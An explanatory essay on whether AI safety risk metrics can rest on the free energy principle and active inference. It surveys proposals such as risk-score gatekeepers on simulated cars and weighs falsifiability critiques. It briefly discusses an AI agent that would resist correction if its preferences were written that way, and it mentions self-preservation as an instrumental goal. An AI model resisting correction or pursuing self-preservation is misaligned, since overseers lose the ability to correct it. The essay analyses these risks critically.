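# Should AI safety metrics rest on the free energy principle or other unfalsifiable theories of agency?

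## The free energy principle, Bayesian decision theory and AI risk metrics

The free energy principle holds that any system that keeps its boundary and its typical states over time can be described mathematically as minimising a single quantity, variational free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it about twenty years ago as a theory of the brain, and he and his colleagues later extended it to everything that persists. Some researchers now want to use the principle, or the theory of agents that developed around it, to measure how risky an AI system is.

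A risk metric condenses what someone knows about a system into a number that bears on a decision. An evaluator may use it to rank systems or actions so that the worst get attention first, which requires only that the order be right. An operator may use it as a trigger, so that a person or another program takes over when the number crosses a threshold. This also requires the threshold to mean the same thing in use as it did in testing. A developer may cite the metric as evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy, but then the number has to track actual harm. Someone can compute a number exactly from a long-established formula and still learn nothing about harm.

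### One decision, worked with Bayes' rule

Bayesian decision theory is the established way to act on uncertain beliefs. An agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives, then chooses the action with the highest expected utility (or the lowest expected loss, where loss is negative utility).

Suppose a plant has a hidden hazard on one day in ten. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the hazard is present and 0.2 if it is not. Stopping the plant causes a loss of 10 units either way. Keeping it running causes a loss of 50 units if the hazard is present and no loss if it is not. Before any alarm, keeping the plant running has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, which is less than 10, so the operator keeps it running.

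Then the alarm sounds. The probability that the hazard is present and the alarm sounds is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that there is no hazard but the alarm sounds anyway is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The total probability of an alarm is therefore 0.27, so the probability of a hazard given the alarm is 0.09/0.27, or one third. Continuing to run now has an expected loss of 50/3, about 16.7 units, so the operator should stop. Stopping is the better choice whenever the probability of a hazard is above 0.2, the ratio of the two losses.

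Many people would guess well above one third, because the alarm catches nine hazards in ten. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives a more extreme medical example. A disease affects 1% of patients, and a test detects 95% of cases and correctly clears 85% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only a 6% chance of having the disease.

Bayes' theorem gives the one third only after somebody has measured or chosen the 0.1, the 0.9 and the 0.2. Somebody also has to measure or choose the 50, because decision theory doesn't supply it. Any free-energy score will likewise depend on numbers that somebody has to measure or choose, however much mathematics it uses.

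### From Bayes' rule to variational free energy

The operator's probabilities make up a small generative model, which Da Costa, Parr and colleagues define in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) as a joint probability distribution over hidden states and the observations they cause. The hidden state x is the presence or absence of the hazard, and the observation o is the alarm or silence. The model consists of four numbers: 0.09 for hazard and alarm, 0.01 for hazard and silence, 0.18 for no hazard and alarm, and 0.72 for no hazard and silence. The operator can use it to infer from an observation whether the hazard is present now, or to simulate future days by working from hidden states to observations.

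Inference was easy because there were only two causes to sum over, but realistic models have far more. De Vries notes that for a modest model with 80 parameters, each with 10 possible values, the exact sum would have 10^80 terms, about the number of electrons in the universe. Variational inference avoids this sum. It approximates the exact posterior (the belief that Bayes' theorem prescribes after the observation) with a belief q, and adjusts q to minimize a score called the variational free energy.

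Building it takes two ingredients. The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. An observation that the model treated as certain has zero surprise, and rarer ones have more. The unit is the nat, which is the bit's counterpart for natural logarithms, and the word implies no feeling on anyone's part. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

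KL(q || p) = Σ q(x) ln [ q(x) / p(x) ]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p generally changes its value, so it is not strictly a distance.

Variational free energy compares the proposed belief with the generative model itself:

F(q) = Σ q(x) ln [ q(x) / p(x, o) ]

By the product rule of probability, p(x, o) = p(x | o) p(o). Substituting this splits the logarithm in two:

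F(q) = Σ q(x) ln [ q(x) / p(x | o) ] − Σ q(x) ln p(o)

The first sum is the KL divergence from the proposed belief to the exact posterior. In the second, ln p(o) does not depend on x and the probabilities q(x) add up to 1, so the sum is just ln p(o). Hence

F(q) = KL(q || posterior) − ln p(o)

Since the divergence is never negative, F is never less than the surprise, and it equals the surprise exactly when q is the Bayesian posterior. F is useful in practice because its definition doesn't include the posterior or p(o), which are both hard to compute, so one can lower F without knowing either.

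In the plant, the alarm had probability 0.27, so its surprise is −ln 0.27 = 1.309 nats. No belief about the hazard can change that. What a belief can change is the divergence on top of it:

| Belief that the hazard is present | Divergence from the posterior | Surprise | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (exact posterior) | 0 | 1.309 | 1.309 |
| 1/2 | 0.059 | 1.309 | 1.368 |
| 1/10 (ignores the alarm) | 0.150 | 1.309 | 1.459 |

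An operator who shrugs and calls it fifty-fifty pays 0.059 nats for the error. One who ignores the alarm altogether pays more.

The table does not include the costs of 10 units for stopping and 50 for an accident, and making the accident a thousand times worse would not change F. Variational free energy measures how well a belief fits a model and an observation. On its own, it does not measure how bad any outcome would be. At the original costs, the exact operator and the fifty-fifty operator would both stop the plant. If stopping cost 20 units instead of 10, the exact operator would keep the plant running, because the expected accident cost of 16.7 is less than 20, but the fifty-fifty operator would stop it, because 25 is more than 20. The difference in free energy between them would still be 0.059 nats. A risk metric based on free energy therefore also needs preferences over outcomes.

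### Adding preferences: active inference

Active inference is a theory in which agents perceive by lowering variational free energy and act by choosing the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a second quantity calculated from the outcomes they predict for each plan.

An agent's preferences are represented as probabilities. Da Costa and colleagues call this an "optimism bias" because the agent's model assigns high probability to the sensations the agent prefers, and the agent then acts to make them occur. The negative logarithm of this preference distribution, p̃(o), serves as a loss function. If a plant's designers assign a preference probability of 0.99 to a quiet day and 0.01 to an accident, the loss is 0.01 nats for the quiet day and 4.6 nats for the accident.

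For a plan π, the expected free energy is

G(π) = E[ −ln p̃(o) ] − E[ KL( q(x | o, π) || q(x | π) ) ]

Both averages are over the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan. G is the expected cost of the plan's outcomes under the preference distribution, minus the expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects its observations to shift its beliefs about the hidden state. A lower G is better. Other presentations divide G into different terms, but two of the AI safety proposals use this form: *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) and *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025).

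Writers on active inference often say that agents "minimise surprise", but they use the phrase for both −ln p(o), where p is a forecast, and −ln p̃(o), where p̃ describes preferred outcomes. An accident that the operator foresees with certainty has zero surprise in the first sense but high surprise in the second. If a safety argument switches between the two senses without saying so, its conclusion is about a different quantity from its premises.

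### From a learning algorithm to a principle about everything

The mathematics of the free energy principle began as a solution to a computing problem. In *The Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995) wanted to train a generative model on patterns such as images, but the model could produce each pattern in exponentially many ways. They therefore maximised an easily computed lower bound on the probability of the data. This bound is variational free energy with its sign reversed, and machine learning researchers still use it, calling it the "evidence lower bound". Using it this way requires no beliefs about brains or life, and the method is useful if the trained model is good.

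*The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, a 2025 paper that discusses Friston's work alongside other theories of learning, identifies three problems that he tried to bring under one quantity. The first was how organisms hold off decay, which he recast as keeping long-run surprise low. The second was how brains could do anything like Bayesian inference when the exact calculation is so hard, and variational free energy offered a substitute that was easier to compute. The third was how to explain action. Other theories used reward, while Friston linked higher value to lower surprise.

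Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, extended the idea beyond the brain to any random dynamical system, with or without neurons, that has stable long-run statistics and a Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside once their values are known; Da Costa and colleagues give the skin as an example. Using what he called a heuristic proof and simulations of a primordial soup, Friston concluded that the inside of such a system will appear to minimise free energy, and so will appear to infer what lies outside.

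By 2022 the principle covered "things" in general. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) explain that the usual question in biology is what things must do to exist, and that they ask instead, "if things exist, what must they do?" They call the principle almost tautological, compare it with the principle of least action in physics, and accept that, as a mathematical statement, it is not falsifiable.

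Researchers have used the same mathematics to train machine-learning models, to explain how the brain works and to describe anything that persists. Evidence for one of these uses is not automatically evidence for the others. Variational methods train good image models, but this does not show that brains use them, and neither finding would show that a free-energy score predicts accidents.

### Who wants this for AI safety, and why

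AI safety researchers have been interested in the free energy principle since at least 2018. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for work on making AI systems do what people intend, has posts on the subject by Jan Kulveit, including "Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs", written with Rose Hadshar. It also has posts by Roman Leventov, who has proposed refinements and replied to critics. A 2022 post, "Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence", recommends a textbook on the theory to alignment researchers. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same intermediate ones, such as resources or self-preservation. A theory of agents that keep themselves in predictable, preferred surroundings is clearly relevant to this tendency.

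Even sympathisers find active inference hard to explain and its literature hard to read. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), a podcast interview, Kulveit warned that the theory is difficult to explain in two hours and called the presentation in many of the original papers "sort of horrible". De Vries, who wants engineers to adopt the theory, also considers the literature difficult for them to penetrate. This is a more serious problem for a safety metric than for a theory of the brain, because regulators and auditors have to be able to see what a score depends on.

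Above all, the proponents hope to gain a single formalism. In ordinary engineering, a robot's perception, planning and control come from different disciplines with different objectives, and its safety limits may come from yet another. De Vries argues that active inference can put perception, learning, planning and control under one objective, though he presents no benchmark comparisons with existing methods. With a preference distribution that records what people want to avoid, the same formalism also seems to yield a measure of risk.

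Walters and colleagues take this step. They attach "gatekeepers" to simulated cars on a highway. Each gatekeeper simulates the next few moments of traffic and switches its car to a more defensive driving style when a score called Cumulative Risk Exposure crosses a threshold. They present the framework as attractive because stakeholders need only specify their preferences over outcomes, and because it accounts for uncertainty in both the world model and the preferences. They contrast it with safety proposals that call for massive amounts of data or arbitrarily complex models of the world.

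Wen makes a stronger claim, that a system built on active inference would be safer by design. His architecture uses a language model to write out an agent's beliefs and preferences as separate statements in plain language, so that people can read and correct them. He also expects the drive to minimise surprise to make agents cautious and open to correction. The first idea depends on whether the written statements govern the system's behaviour, which an experiment could check; Wen proposes experiments but reports none. The second is complicated by the double meaning of surprise, because an agent whose preference distribution gives low probability to being corrected would resist correction to avoid surprise. Whether an agent accepts correction therefore depends on what someone wrote into that distribution, not on the drive itself.

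A related hope is that active inference agents will be averse to risk. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) argues that in settings such as robot-assisted surgery and algorithmic trading, these agents avoid options that could bring a large loss, even when the average payoff is neutral. The paper also acknowledges that an agent which simply maximises expected reward will behave identically if its designers tune the reward function. This substantially weakens the safety argument for choosing active inference, since the caution depends on the numbers designers supply rather than on the theory.

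Other researchers would use the theory to measure AI systems built in other ways. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), which Friston co-wrote, proposes grading the agency of AI systems and matching governance to the grade. Its worked example is a toy maze with cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other and a cue that reveals which arm has the cheese. The measure is empowerment, the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about what it observes next. At the start the agent has 1 bit, because it is equally uncertain about what it will find on the left and on the right. After it visits the cue it has about 1.585 bits, because its three actions now lead to distinct results. After it enters either arm its empowerment is zero, because it cannot leave.

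Wilson and colleagues use these empowerment values to define low, intermediate and high "agency phenotypes". They suggest that only physical constraints work on the lowest, while the highest requires shaping its preferences. The maze example gives this scheme little support, because one agent passes through all three grades in a single maze, so the score describes the agent's situation at least as much as the agent. The score also depends on how observations are recorded. Wilson and colleagues report that in a standard software version of the maze, which records observations in more detail, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent moves. The definition of empowerment also does not use the free energy principle; Daniel Polani, a co-author of the paper, introduced the measure with two colleagues in 2005. The paper argues that lowering free energy tends to raise empowerment, but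 that connection is not yet a reason to think either quantity tracks danger.

Other programmes are more modest. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) treats other agents' preferences as hidden states to infer, aiming to make behaviour more considerate. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) applies the framework to agents built on language models. It claims no categorical difference from reinforcement learning, the standard method of training agents on reward, and values active inference as a "compact design language". On that view, the theory is worth using if it helps engineers build good systems, and its status as a principle about all persisting things hardly matters.

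### The question

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would prove it wrong. "This alarm catches 90% of hazards" is falsifiable, because a long run of missed hazards would refute it, whereas "the alarm will either sound or stay silent" is not.

Unfalsifiability is not a defect in mathematics, and nobody expects an experiment to overturn Bayes' theorem or the derivation of F above. The problem arises when people treat such mathematics as support for a metric's claims about the world, for instance that a score above 2 means a crash is likely. That claim can be false even though the theorem behind the score is true. Anyone judging a free-energy metric therefore needs to know which of its claims could fail a test, whether they have passed one, and whether the score improves on the expected loss that the plant operator calculated from five numbers. Metrics based on Bayesian decision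 theory need the same scrutiny, because its theorems are no more open to refutation than Friston's.

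## Separating the claims that can fail from those that cannot

Papers about free-energy metrics mix several kinds of statement, often within one paragraph. Anyone judging a metric can start by sorting them into four kinds, because an observation that refutes one kind may not refute the others.

A theorem follows from definitions and assumptions. A process theory is a specific, testable account of how a given system carries out what a general principle describes. A model of a particular system supplies the actual states, probabilities and costs. A measured prediction states what someone will find on looking. The plant with the unreliable alarm has one of each:

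| Kind of claim | Example from the plant | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Bayes' theorem | A mistake in the proof |
| Process theory | Operators revise their beliefs about the hazard by Bayes' theorem | Operators who hear the alarm go on acting as if the hazard had probability 0.1 |
| Model of a particular system | This plant has a hazard on one day in ten, and its alarm sounds with probability 0.9 or 0.2 | Plant records that show other rates |
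| Measured prediction | Of the next 300 alarms, about 100 will be real hazards | A count far from 100 |

Suppose that 150 of the 300 alarms are real. Chance alone would rarely push the count outside 84 to 116, so at least one of the three probabilities is probably wrong for this plant. The count is not evidence about Bayes' theorem or how operators think. A count of exactly 100 would support the plant model, but it would not add support for the theorem, which does not depend on such evidence.

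A theorem can also be true but useless for a given system if the system does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Whether the system meets them is an empirical question, so the claim that it does belongs with the model of that system.

### Sorting four sentences

In *The math is not the territory*, Andrews (2021) cites the claim, from a 2018 paper by Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues, that systems are alive if, and only if, their active inference entails a generative model. Andrews points out that anyone who models a system with the free energy principle has already assumed a Markov blanket and a steady state, and that these assumptions guarantee the generative model. The claim is therefore a theorem or a definition, and no observation of a bacterium could count against it. To make it falsifiable, someone would need separate tests for being alive and for having a generative model, and would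 then have to look for things that pass only one of them.

Predictive coding is the idea that feedback pathways in the brain carry predictions while feedforward pathways carry prediction errors. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, calls it arguably the most influential and distinctive part of the free-energy literature. It is a process theory, and it can fail, because neuroscientists could record from the feedforward pathways and find nothing that tracks errors.

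Two more sentences come from *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023), which describes an experiment on rat neurons. The first proposes that the cultured neurons behave like a single-layer network with two groups of cells and 32 inputs. This is a model of a particular system, and a different network might fit the recordings better. The second reports that predictions of the connection strengths were off by less than 4%, so it includes both a prediction and its measured result.

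The same distinction applies to safety proposals. Wen's expectation that active inference will make AI agents cautious is a prediction that can only be tested by building such agents and observing them, although it sounds like a consequence of the theory.

### Least action or Noether's theorem

Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle with Hamilton's principle of least action. Physicists can assign a number called the action to every path a thrown ball might take between two points in a given time. The ball takes a path where small changes leave the action unchanged, to a first approximation.

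Friston and colleagues concede that the free energy principle is probably not useful on its own, just as the principle of least action does not tell anyone how to throw a ball. A physicist who adds the ball's mass and the pull of gravity can simulate its flight. Similarly, a modeller who adds a generative model can simulate an agent, and has then committed to a specific, falsifiable theory. Friston and colleagues also allow that the principle itself may be falsifiable insofar as its assumptions are meant to describe some particular group of real things. This qualification separates the mathematical statement from the claim that brains, or AI systems, are the kind of thing the statement describes.

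Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, had already objected to the comparison with the principle of least action. They agree that the free energy principle is an interpretation that no experiment can refute, but deny that the principle of least action has the same status. The link between an action and its equations of motion is pure mathematics, but physicists also claim that real physical systems obey equations of this sort. Many conceivable systems do not. If most of nature had turned out to be like them, the principle would have failed as physics, though its mathematics would still be valid. Millidge and colleagues say that nobody has yet brought thermodynamics or systems with friction-like losses under the principle.

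They prefer to compare the free energy principle with Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws. For example, if the laws governing a system do not change over time, its energy is conserved. The theorem doesn't assert that any real system has the symmetry. Similarly, the free energy principle starts from a system with a Markov blanket and a steady state, and concludes that its behaviour can be read as approximate Bayesian inference. Friston and colleagues largely accept this. In a footnote, they call Noether's theorem perhaps a better analogy and credit Millidge for it.

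The two sides now hardly disagree about logical status. But the Noether comparison still makes the free energy principle look too strong in one respect, because Noether's theorem yields a measurable quantity while the principle yields an interpretation. If a pendulum loses energy, a physicist learns that it is not an isolated system with the assumed symmetry. Millidge and colleagues stress that the free energy principle, in its general form, makes no specific prediction about how a system will behave. Researchers have to know a system's dynamics before they can write down its free energy.

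We can't learn how an AI system will behave from the free energy principle alone, because that behavior is part of the input. A score like the one Walters and colleagues compute for simulated cars avoids this problem, but only because its forecasts come from a traffic model that somebody chose, so they are only as good as that model.

Millidge and colleagues suggest asking whether the free energy principle applies to a system instead of whether it can be falsified. The principle assumes a steady state, yet every organism ages and dies. It also assumes that outside influences reach the inside of a system only through its Markov blanket, but X-rays pass through the skull and act on neurons directly. Real systems can meet these assumptions at best approximately, and it remains unclear how far the conclusions hold under that approximation. If brains turned out to violate the assumptions badly,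 the principle would not apply to them, but it would not have been falsified.

### Which assumption takes the blame

Gershman accepts that the free energy principle is "unobjectionable" as mathematics, but argues that as a theory it has no fixed set of predictions, because its applications differ in their generative models, approximations and proposed neural mechanisms. He does not regard this as fatal, but it means that when a prediction fails, researchers have to work out which assumption was wrong.

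The plant example shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose a psychologist proposes that operators can hold only three beliefs about the hazard, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and that they settle on the one with the lowest variational free energy. After an alarm, the free energies are 1.459, 1.368 and 2.014 nats, so the operators should settle on 0.5, whereas an exact Bayesian would settle on one third. If stopping the plant costs 20 units, the operators would stop it and the exact Bayesian would keep it running.

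That is a proper test. Suppose the operators keep going. The psychologist might conclude that people can hold more than three beliefs, or that the limit of three holds but these operators assign an accident a loss of 35 units instead of 50. In the second case, a belief of 0.5 gives an expected loss of 17.5, so they were right to carry on. Either revision leaves the formula for variational free energy unchanged. An experimenter can choose between them only by measuring the losses or the beliefs separately.

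If the allowed beliefs are unrestricted, there is even less to test. The belief with the lowest variational free energy is then the exact posterior, so, as Gershman notes, the predictions match those of every other method that computes the posterior correctly. Distinctive predictions come from restricting the beliefs. One common restriction treats the parts of a belief as independent, so someone estimating a stranger's height and weight would ignore the fact that tall people tend to be heavier. This restriction produces systematic errors, and Gershman cites studies that found errors of this kind in human behaviour. But the approximation is often good, and its predictions are then hard to distinguish from those of exact inference.

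Friston and his colleagues derived predictive coding by also assuming that the brain's generative model is a hierarchy, that beliefs at different levels are independent and bell-shaped, that a quadratic curve approximates the free energy well enough, and that the brain descends this curve step by step. Gershman finds ample empirical support for the resulting theory, but the evidence supports the combination of assumptions, and some researchers keep free-energy minimisation while dropping predictive coding. Similarly, when a developer reports that a free-energy score predicted failures well, the success may be due to the simulator, the choice of preferences or an approximation, and an evaluator cannot tell which until someone has varied them one at a time.

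### The model and the thing modelled

Andrews goes further and argues that asking whether the free energy principle is true is a category mistake. The argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between a model's structure, such as a set of equations, and its construal, which is what a scientist takes the structure to stand for. In 1910 Alfred Lotka proposed a system of equations for chemical reactions that speed themselves up. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied during the First World War, when fishing nearly stopped. Fish counts could have refuted Volterra's model of the Adriatic, but they could not have refuted the equations themselves and had no bearing on Lotka's chemistry.

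Andrews wants to keep the name "free energy principle" for the mathematical structure alone, and accepts that this makes it "an empty formalism". One reason for restricting the name is that researchers have combined the same mathematics with contradictory views. They disagree about whether the brain builds internal representations of the world, and about whether dualism or materialism is true. A principle that included all of these views would be inconsistent. Because the mathematics is compatible with each view, it cannot be evidence for any one of them. It also cannot be evidence for Wen's hope that active-inference agents will accept correction, since it can equally describe agents that resist correction.

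Andrews also objects that Gershman's critique is really about process theories. Gershman says this himself, so the two agree on how to sort the claims and differ mainly over what to call each group.

The more serious dispute is about reification, the mistake of treating a feature of a model as a feature of the world. Variational free energy is a purely statistical quantity, but its formula resembles that of a physical energy in thermodynamics, and Andrews warns against reading it as something physical in the organism. The same mistake is possible with the generative model, a joint probability distribution that a scientist can use to describe a bacterium even if the bacterium doesn't contain one.

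Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) argue in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that it is itself a fallacy to accuse the free energy principle of confusing the map with the territory. Friston explains his position more accessibly in *The Physics of 'As If'*. He says the brain looks "as if" it infers the causes of its sensations under a generative model, and by "as if" he means a mathematical equivalence with several possible interpretations. He compares this to how an astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly, at the scale of orbits, by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, though someone planning to land there needs to know about the craters.

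The comparison helps Friston less than it may seem to. Astronomers know the sphere is an adequate model because they have checked the positions it predicts against the sky. We need a similar check to know whether a description in terms of inference works as well for neurons at some scale. *Response to Karl Friston*, a reply on the same site, instead says that the principle holds in an idealised model, as Galileo's law about balls rolling between slopes holds without friction, and does not consider this a flaw.

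The philosophers Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff defend a stronger reading, in which some free-energy models do describe their targets, at least partly and approximately. They accuse opponents of a "literalist fallacy", which is to assume that a realist must find every piece of the mathematics inside the organism, fail to find it, and conclude that the model is only a useful fiction. They offer the effectiveness of a family of active-inference models of eye movements as initial evidence for realism. That seems a reasonable inference about eye movements, but each model has to be judged separately, because success there doesn't carry over to a model of something else.

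An evaluator who fits a preference distribution to an AI system's behaviour may have a good tool for predicting more of that behaviour. The claim that something inside the system plays the role of those preferences goes further. Testing it requires intervening on the supposed part and checking whether behaviour changes as the model predicts.

### The experiment on cultured neurons

Isomura and colleagues (2023) tried an intervention of this kind on living cells. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) had tested whether the responses of cultured neurons were consistent with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. This is a weak test if the modeller can adjust the observer to fit the data. The 2023 study added drug interventions and forecasts.

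The researchers grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. A computer switched two hidden sources on and off at random and turned them into 32 electrical inputs. Half of the inputs copied the first source with probability 75% and the second with probability 25%, and the other half did the reverse. The neurons received only these mixtures, so the task resembled following one speaker in a noisy room. Each of the 100 sessions delivered the same sequence of 256 patterns, one per second.

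Over the sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some mainly to the other. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning reduced this change, which suggests that the neurons had altered their connections.

To link this to free energy, Isomura and colleagues modelled the culture as a simple neural network whose activity reduces a cost function. Earlier mathematical work had shown that this function has the same form as variational free energy for a certain class of generative models. In this translation, neural activity stands for beliefs about the sources, connection strengths for what the network has learned about the mixing, and firing thresholds for the prior probability that a source is on.

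Translating the thresholds into priors led to a prediction about drugs. In simulations, the network learned to separate the sources when its prior was 0.5, the true value, but did much less well when it was 0.2 or 0.8. The researchers then treated some cultures with diazepam, which makes neurons less excitable, and others with bicuculline, which makes them more excitable. Both drugs suppressed the specialisation, as the simulations had suggested. This is a real test, but it doesn't distinguish very well between theories, because many accounts of learning would also predict that neurons learn badly when drugs make them much too quiet or much too active.

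The forecast is more impressive. Isomura and colleagues fitted the network to the first 10 sessions and used the cost function to predict sessions 11 to 100 without further data. Across 30 experiments the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the neuronal responses in the final session.

Three details affect how much to make of these figures. The 4% is a squared error divided by the squared size of the connections, so the typical error could be as much as a fifth of their size. Nobody measured the connections directly either. The "observed" strengths are estimates that come from fitting the same network model to the recordings, which gives the model a hand in both sides of the comparison. And because every session repeated one sequence of stimuli, the main forecast concerned how the cultures would change with practice, not how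 they would handle a new sequence. (In a further set of cultures the researchers varied how thoroughly they mixed the sources, and report that learning still followed the free-energy gradient.)

Even so, the forecast could have failed. Isomura and colleagues assumed that activity and learning both reduce the same cost function, so that recordings of activity reveal how the connections will change. A failed forecast would have counted against this process theory and the single-layer network, but not against the free energy principle. The researchers could have tried another network with another cost function, and hence another generative model. They cite a theorem by which any system that minimises a cost under uncertainty counts as Bayesian in some sense.

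The paper grants that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so finding a mapping from neurons to Bayesian quantities is not enough to validate it. It then presents the successful forecast as validation of the principle in this setting. A more modest reading is that a specific model of learning in cultured neurons did well. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, calls the study the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. The study can support that claim about cultures without supporting a principle about everything that persists.

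Supporters also cite DishBrain, an experiment in which researchers connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of Pong and reported apparent learning within five minutes. *a reply to byrnes on the free energy principle*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, cites it in answer to the complaint that the principle has added no concrete claim about the brain. Here too, the experimenters had to turn the theory into a particular arrangement of stimuli and feedback before they could test anything. Learning in the dish counts in favour of that arrangement, but a failure to learn would not have counted against the general principle.

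### Pseudo-theory, generality and a comparison with consciousness research

The harshest critics see all this as a way to avoid refutation. The preprint *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* calls the principle "fundamentally unscientific" and argues that its defenders interpret every outcome as evidence in its favour and that neuroscientists should retire it immediately. Gomez-Marin (2022) had put a related worry more gently in *Making life and mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*: "Mighty metaphors, turned into mathematical models, can become mindless metaphysics."

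The charge is fair against anyone who presents the theorem as an empirical discovery, but not against anyone who presents it only as a theorem. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* notes that even proponents accept that the principle is a tautology. The preprint also asserts that the principle has not produced "a single novel, testable, and non-retrofit prediction about brain or behavior". The forecast for the cultured neurons looks like a counterexample, since it covered 90 sessions that the model had not seen. A critic can answer that the credit belongs to the network model and its learning rule, which seems right. If defenders would not have blamed the principle for a failed forecast, they cannot credit it with a successful one.

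Testing free-energy claims against rival explanations would help. In The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*, a discussion among four researchers, the theorist Stephanie Palmer says she learned this from hostile reviewers. Her team had found that neurons in the retina carry nearly as much information about the future as is theoretically possible. Reviewers were not persuaded until the team tested whether a standard textbook model of the same neurons would do equally well. The model fell short of the limit, and the result then became much easier to publish. Palmer thinks free-energy research has done less of this testing. A free-energy risk score needs to be tested in the same way against ordinary expected loss.

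Consciousness researchers have had a similar argument about integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with a measure of how far the information in a whole system exceeds that in its separate parts. After some scientists labelled the theory pseudoscience, about a hundred authors defended a version of the charge in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Neuroscience*. They argue that the theory is unscientific because its core claims are "untestable even in principle".

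Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, observes that critics find integrated information theory too precise but object to the free energy principle mainly because it is too general. Integrated information theory assigns a definite amount of consciousness to a system, but there is no agreed, independent way to check that amount. The free energy principle doesn't specify an amount of anything until someone adds a model. Kearney does regard active inference, as a process theory, as falsifiable.

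Integrated information theory also inspired a practical measure, the Perturbational Complexity Index, which according to Kearney has had clinical success in predicting which non-communicative patients will recover. Doctors can compare its predictions with patients' outcomes whether or not the theory is correct. A free-energy risk metric can be tested in the same way, because crashes, unlike consciousness, are publicly observable. Its designers can state in advance how often systems with a given score will cause harm, then compare that prediction with how often they do.

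## Checking what the principle implies for a particular AI system

A developer who cites the free energy principle as evidence that an AI system is safe is claiming both that the system meets the principle's conditions and that safety follows from them.

### What the principle assumes

The principle sorts variables into four groups. In the plant with the unreliable alarm, they affect one another like this:

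> plant → alarm → operator's memory → stop lever → plant

The plant is external and the operator's memory is internal. The alarm is a sensory state, the lever is an active state, and together they form the boundary. No arrow runs directly between the plant and the memory.

The Markov blanket condition concerns probabilities rather than the arrows in a diagram. Given the present state of the alarm and the lever, the operator's memory must carry no further information about the plant.

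The steady-state condition requires that, over the long run, the system spends a fixed share of its time in each of its possible states. If the plant has a hazard on one day in ten this decade, it must have hazards at the same rate next decade. The principle mainly concerns steady states that need a constant supply of energy, such as that of a living body. Millidge and colleagues explain that the theory takes the steady state as an axiom. It describes how a system behaves once it has reached a steady state, but doesn't address whether the system will reach one.

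The arrows do not guarantee the independence. Suppose a hazard lasts all day, the alarm gives one independent reading in the morning and another in the afternoon, and the operator touches the lever only in the evening. If the alarm sounds in the afternoon, the probability of a hazard given that reading alone is 0.33. It rises to 0.69 if the operator remembers that the alarm also sounded in the morning, and falls to 0.06 if the operator remembers that it was silent. The memory carries information about the plant that the present state of the boundary does not, even though all of that information came in through the alarm. Any system that remembers its inputs can violate the blanket condition in this way.

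### Where the derivation fails

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, went through the argument that Friston published in 2013 for any system with a blanket. They divide it into six steps:

1. Describe the system as a ball on a landscape whose height is surprise, so that common states lie in the valleys. The ball rolls downhill, circulates along the slopes and receives random jolts.
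2. Simplify this description so that the internal states respond only to the slope in their own direction, and the active states only to the slope in theirs.
3. Claim that the internal states encode a belief about the outside, and that the same motion also runs downhill on variational free energy.
4. Infer that the divergence between this belief and the exact posterior has no slope, since both descriptions give the same motion.
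5. Infer that the divergence is zero, so the belief is the exact posterior.
6. Conclude that the system appears to have performed Bayesian inference.

Biehl and colleagues found that researchers had used two definitions of a Markov blanket, one based on the arrows and one on statistical independence. They built systems with four variables to show that neither definition implies the other. Even systems that satisfy both can fail at step 2, because the circulating motion can link the groups of variables.

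Later work assumed that such links do not exist. But together with the arrows, that assumption prevents the sensory states from acting directly on the internal ones. In the plant example, the operator could no longer hear the alarm and would learn of it only by feeling the lever move.

Step 3 is false as stated, because Biehl and colleagues found systems for which no suitable belief exists. Step 5 fails because the divergence can have zero slope without being small, and they give an example in which it is as large as one likes. The original argument therefore does not establish that the inside of a system with a blanket looks as if it has correctly inferred what is outside.

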